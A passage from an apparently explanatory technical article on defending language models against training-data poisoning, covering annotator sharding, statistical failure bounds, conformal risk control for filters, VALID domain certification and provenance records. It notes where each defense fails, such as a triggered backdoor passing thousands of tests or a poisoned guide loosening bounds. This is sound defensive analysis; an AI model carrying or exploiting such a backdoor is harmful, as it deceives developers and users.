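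Each model also learns from only one person, who may have odd habits. Cao and colleagues' other method uses overlapping groups, such as every pair of annotators, which would give ten models with 400 examples each. But each annotator would influence four models, and any two together would influence seven, so even a unanimous vote would survive only one dishonest annotator.

With so few sources, the developer should assign shards from a fixed list. A random hash would put five annotators in five separate shards only about 4% of the time.

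Larger datasets allow more sources per shard. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as having 10,461 pairs of responses with four judgments each, from a pool of 227 annotators, or about 184 judgments per person. If the developer divided the annotators into 20 equal groups, each model would learn from about 2,100 judgments. A unanimous vote would survive ten dishonest annotators, who would typically supply about 1,800 judgments between them.

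These figures depend on the sources being separate. Annotators who paste their questions into the same chatbot are in effect one source. Grouping by annotator protects the annotators' judgments but not the responses they compare. If one compromised model wrote those responses, its text appears in every group.

### Testing the finished model

A poisoning certificate describes what the model would do if its training data were different, whereas a statistical guarantee bounds how often the existing model fails on average, regardless of how it was trained.

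Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3%. After 10,000, the bound is about 0.03%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators apply the same calculation to side effects that never appeared in trials.

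A model with a low failure rate can still fail many times if it receives enough queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At a rate of 0.03%, a million queries would lead to about 300 failures.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists this among the minimum requirements for drawing conclusions about a model in use. The poisoned Llama model, for example, could pass thousands of tests if none contained its trigger.

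The bound also applies only at the sampling settings used to compute it. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied an exact version of the bound to repeated responses to one prompt. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words, and they saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0.

A developer can combine the two kinds of guarantee. Suppose 10,000 randomly drawn prompts all receive a safe answer with a certified radius of at least five. The developer can then be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of similar prompts lack this protection. An attack of up to five changes could cause failures only on that 0.03%, but those might be exactly the prompts that interest an attacker.

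### Setting a filter with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses test results to decide how cautious a system should be. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that would work for a filter that blocks responses with a high danger score. The developer collects n test cases, called calibration data, and counts the harmful responses that get through at each setting of the filter. The method picks the least cautious setting for which

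(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable chance of failure. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the setting may let through at most nine harmful responses. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is also a failure.

The proof assumes that the next case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning it was equally likely to appear at any position among them. The chance of failure on that case is then at most α, averaged over random draws of the calibration data. With only 100 calibration cases, the formula can't support an α below about 1%, even if none of them fail.

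The method also requires that a stricter filter never causes more failures. This can be untrue if wrongly refusing an emergency medical question also counts as a failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the failure rate can then exceed the target by a wide margin.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains that the guarantee treats the trained model as fixed. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the model learned from poisoned data, but the developer needs fresh calibration cases that resemble those the model meets in use. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested what happens without that resemblance by calibrating language models on one dataset and using them on another where their usual error rate was above the target. The models missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

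Kotte also gives the smallest share of responses that a system must withhold to reach a target:

(usual failure rate − target) / (1 − target)

The model fine-tuned on 2,400 safety examples gives unsafe answers 4% of the time. A filter would have to withhold at least 3% of its responses to bring the rate among the rest down to 1%, and more if it sometimes blocked safe responses.

### Keeping a model on topic

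Domain certification limits the probability of off-topic responses to any prompt, including adversarial ones. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* does this with an algorithm called VALID, which uses two models. A general model L writes a response y to a prompt x. A small guide model G, which has learned only from text on the permitted topic, estimates the probability of y without seeing the prompt. VALID accepts the response only if

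L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where N is the number of tokens in the response and k sets how strict the test is. If the response fails, L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system abstains. The probability of giving response y is therefore at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

whatever the prompt. Suppose k = 5, T = 1 and the response has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1%, the system will produce that response at most about once in eight billion attempts. If the guide gives each token 10%, as it might for a response on the permitted topic, the formula sets no limit.

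The bound holds whatever data L learned from, even if an attacker wrote all of it. But if the guide's training data is poisoned, the guide could give a harmful response a high probability, which would loosen the bound for that response.

Each bound covers only one exact response, so the model could still be almost certain to give one of a billion paraphrases, even if each has a probability of at most one in a billion.

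The guarantee also reduces performance. In the original tests, a medical question-answering system scored 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per off-topic response, and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured only 31.8% for VALID at 10⁻⁵. They raised the score to 72.4%, almost the same as without a limit, by replacing the guide with a pretrained model they had fine-tuned to recognise off-topic responses.

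A response can be on topic and still be harmful, such as a cleaning assistant's advice to mix bleach with ammonia. The VALID paper acknowledges that the guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so the method probably can't align a model. Because the guide isn't given the prompt, it may also accept "Once a year" from a tax assistant when the user has asked how often to shower.

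### Records, signatures and review

Other measures prove nothing about behaviour but make tampering harder to carry out or easier to trace. Provenance records show who or what produced each example and who has edited it since. Developers need these records to group data by source, and the records also help after a successful poisoning attack, when developers want to find out who supplied the data. *UTrace* (2024) and related papers study this kind of tracing.

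A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since the holder of a secret key signed it. Checking the signature would reveal that an intruder had altered the stored examples, but not that a contractor had written 200 poisoned examples before signing them.

An independent reviewer, meaning someone other than the contributor, can catch wrong labels and notice missing situations, which no poisoning certificate does. The reviewer would probably miss a trait hidden in ordinary-looking text.

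These measures can also strengthen a certificate. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) shows how to exempt examples the developer knows to be clean from randomisation. Gosch and colleagues' version of voting does the same. Suppose trusted staff wrote and signed 800 of 1,000 examples. The developer could train every model on all 800 and divide the other 200 among 20 shards. Each model would learn from 810 examples instead of 50, and the largest possible radius would still be ten. But the certificate would not cover tampering with the 800, so a dishonest staff member could change every vote.

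The table compares what each kind of assurance covers. "On average" means the assurance limits the overall failure rate on inputs like those tested, but does not protect any particular prompt.

| Failure | Poisoning certificate | Statistical guarantee | Domain certification | Records, signatures and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering within the radius changes an answer | Covered | On average | Off-topic responses only | May prevent or expose it |
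| Honest data teach a wrong answer | Not covered | On average | Off-topic responses only | Review may catch it |
| The data omit an important situation | Not covered | Only if the tests include it | Off-topic responses only | Review may catch it |
| The prompt is adversarial or contains a trigger | Only limited edits, with a joint certificate | Only if the tests include such prompts | Off-topic responses only | May expose the examples that planted a trigger |
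| The starting model is compromised | Not covered | On average | Off-topic responses only | Records may reveal an untrusted origin |
| One source supplies more examples than the radius covers | Only if the certificate counts sources | On average | Off-topic responses only | Records can identify the source |
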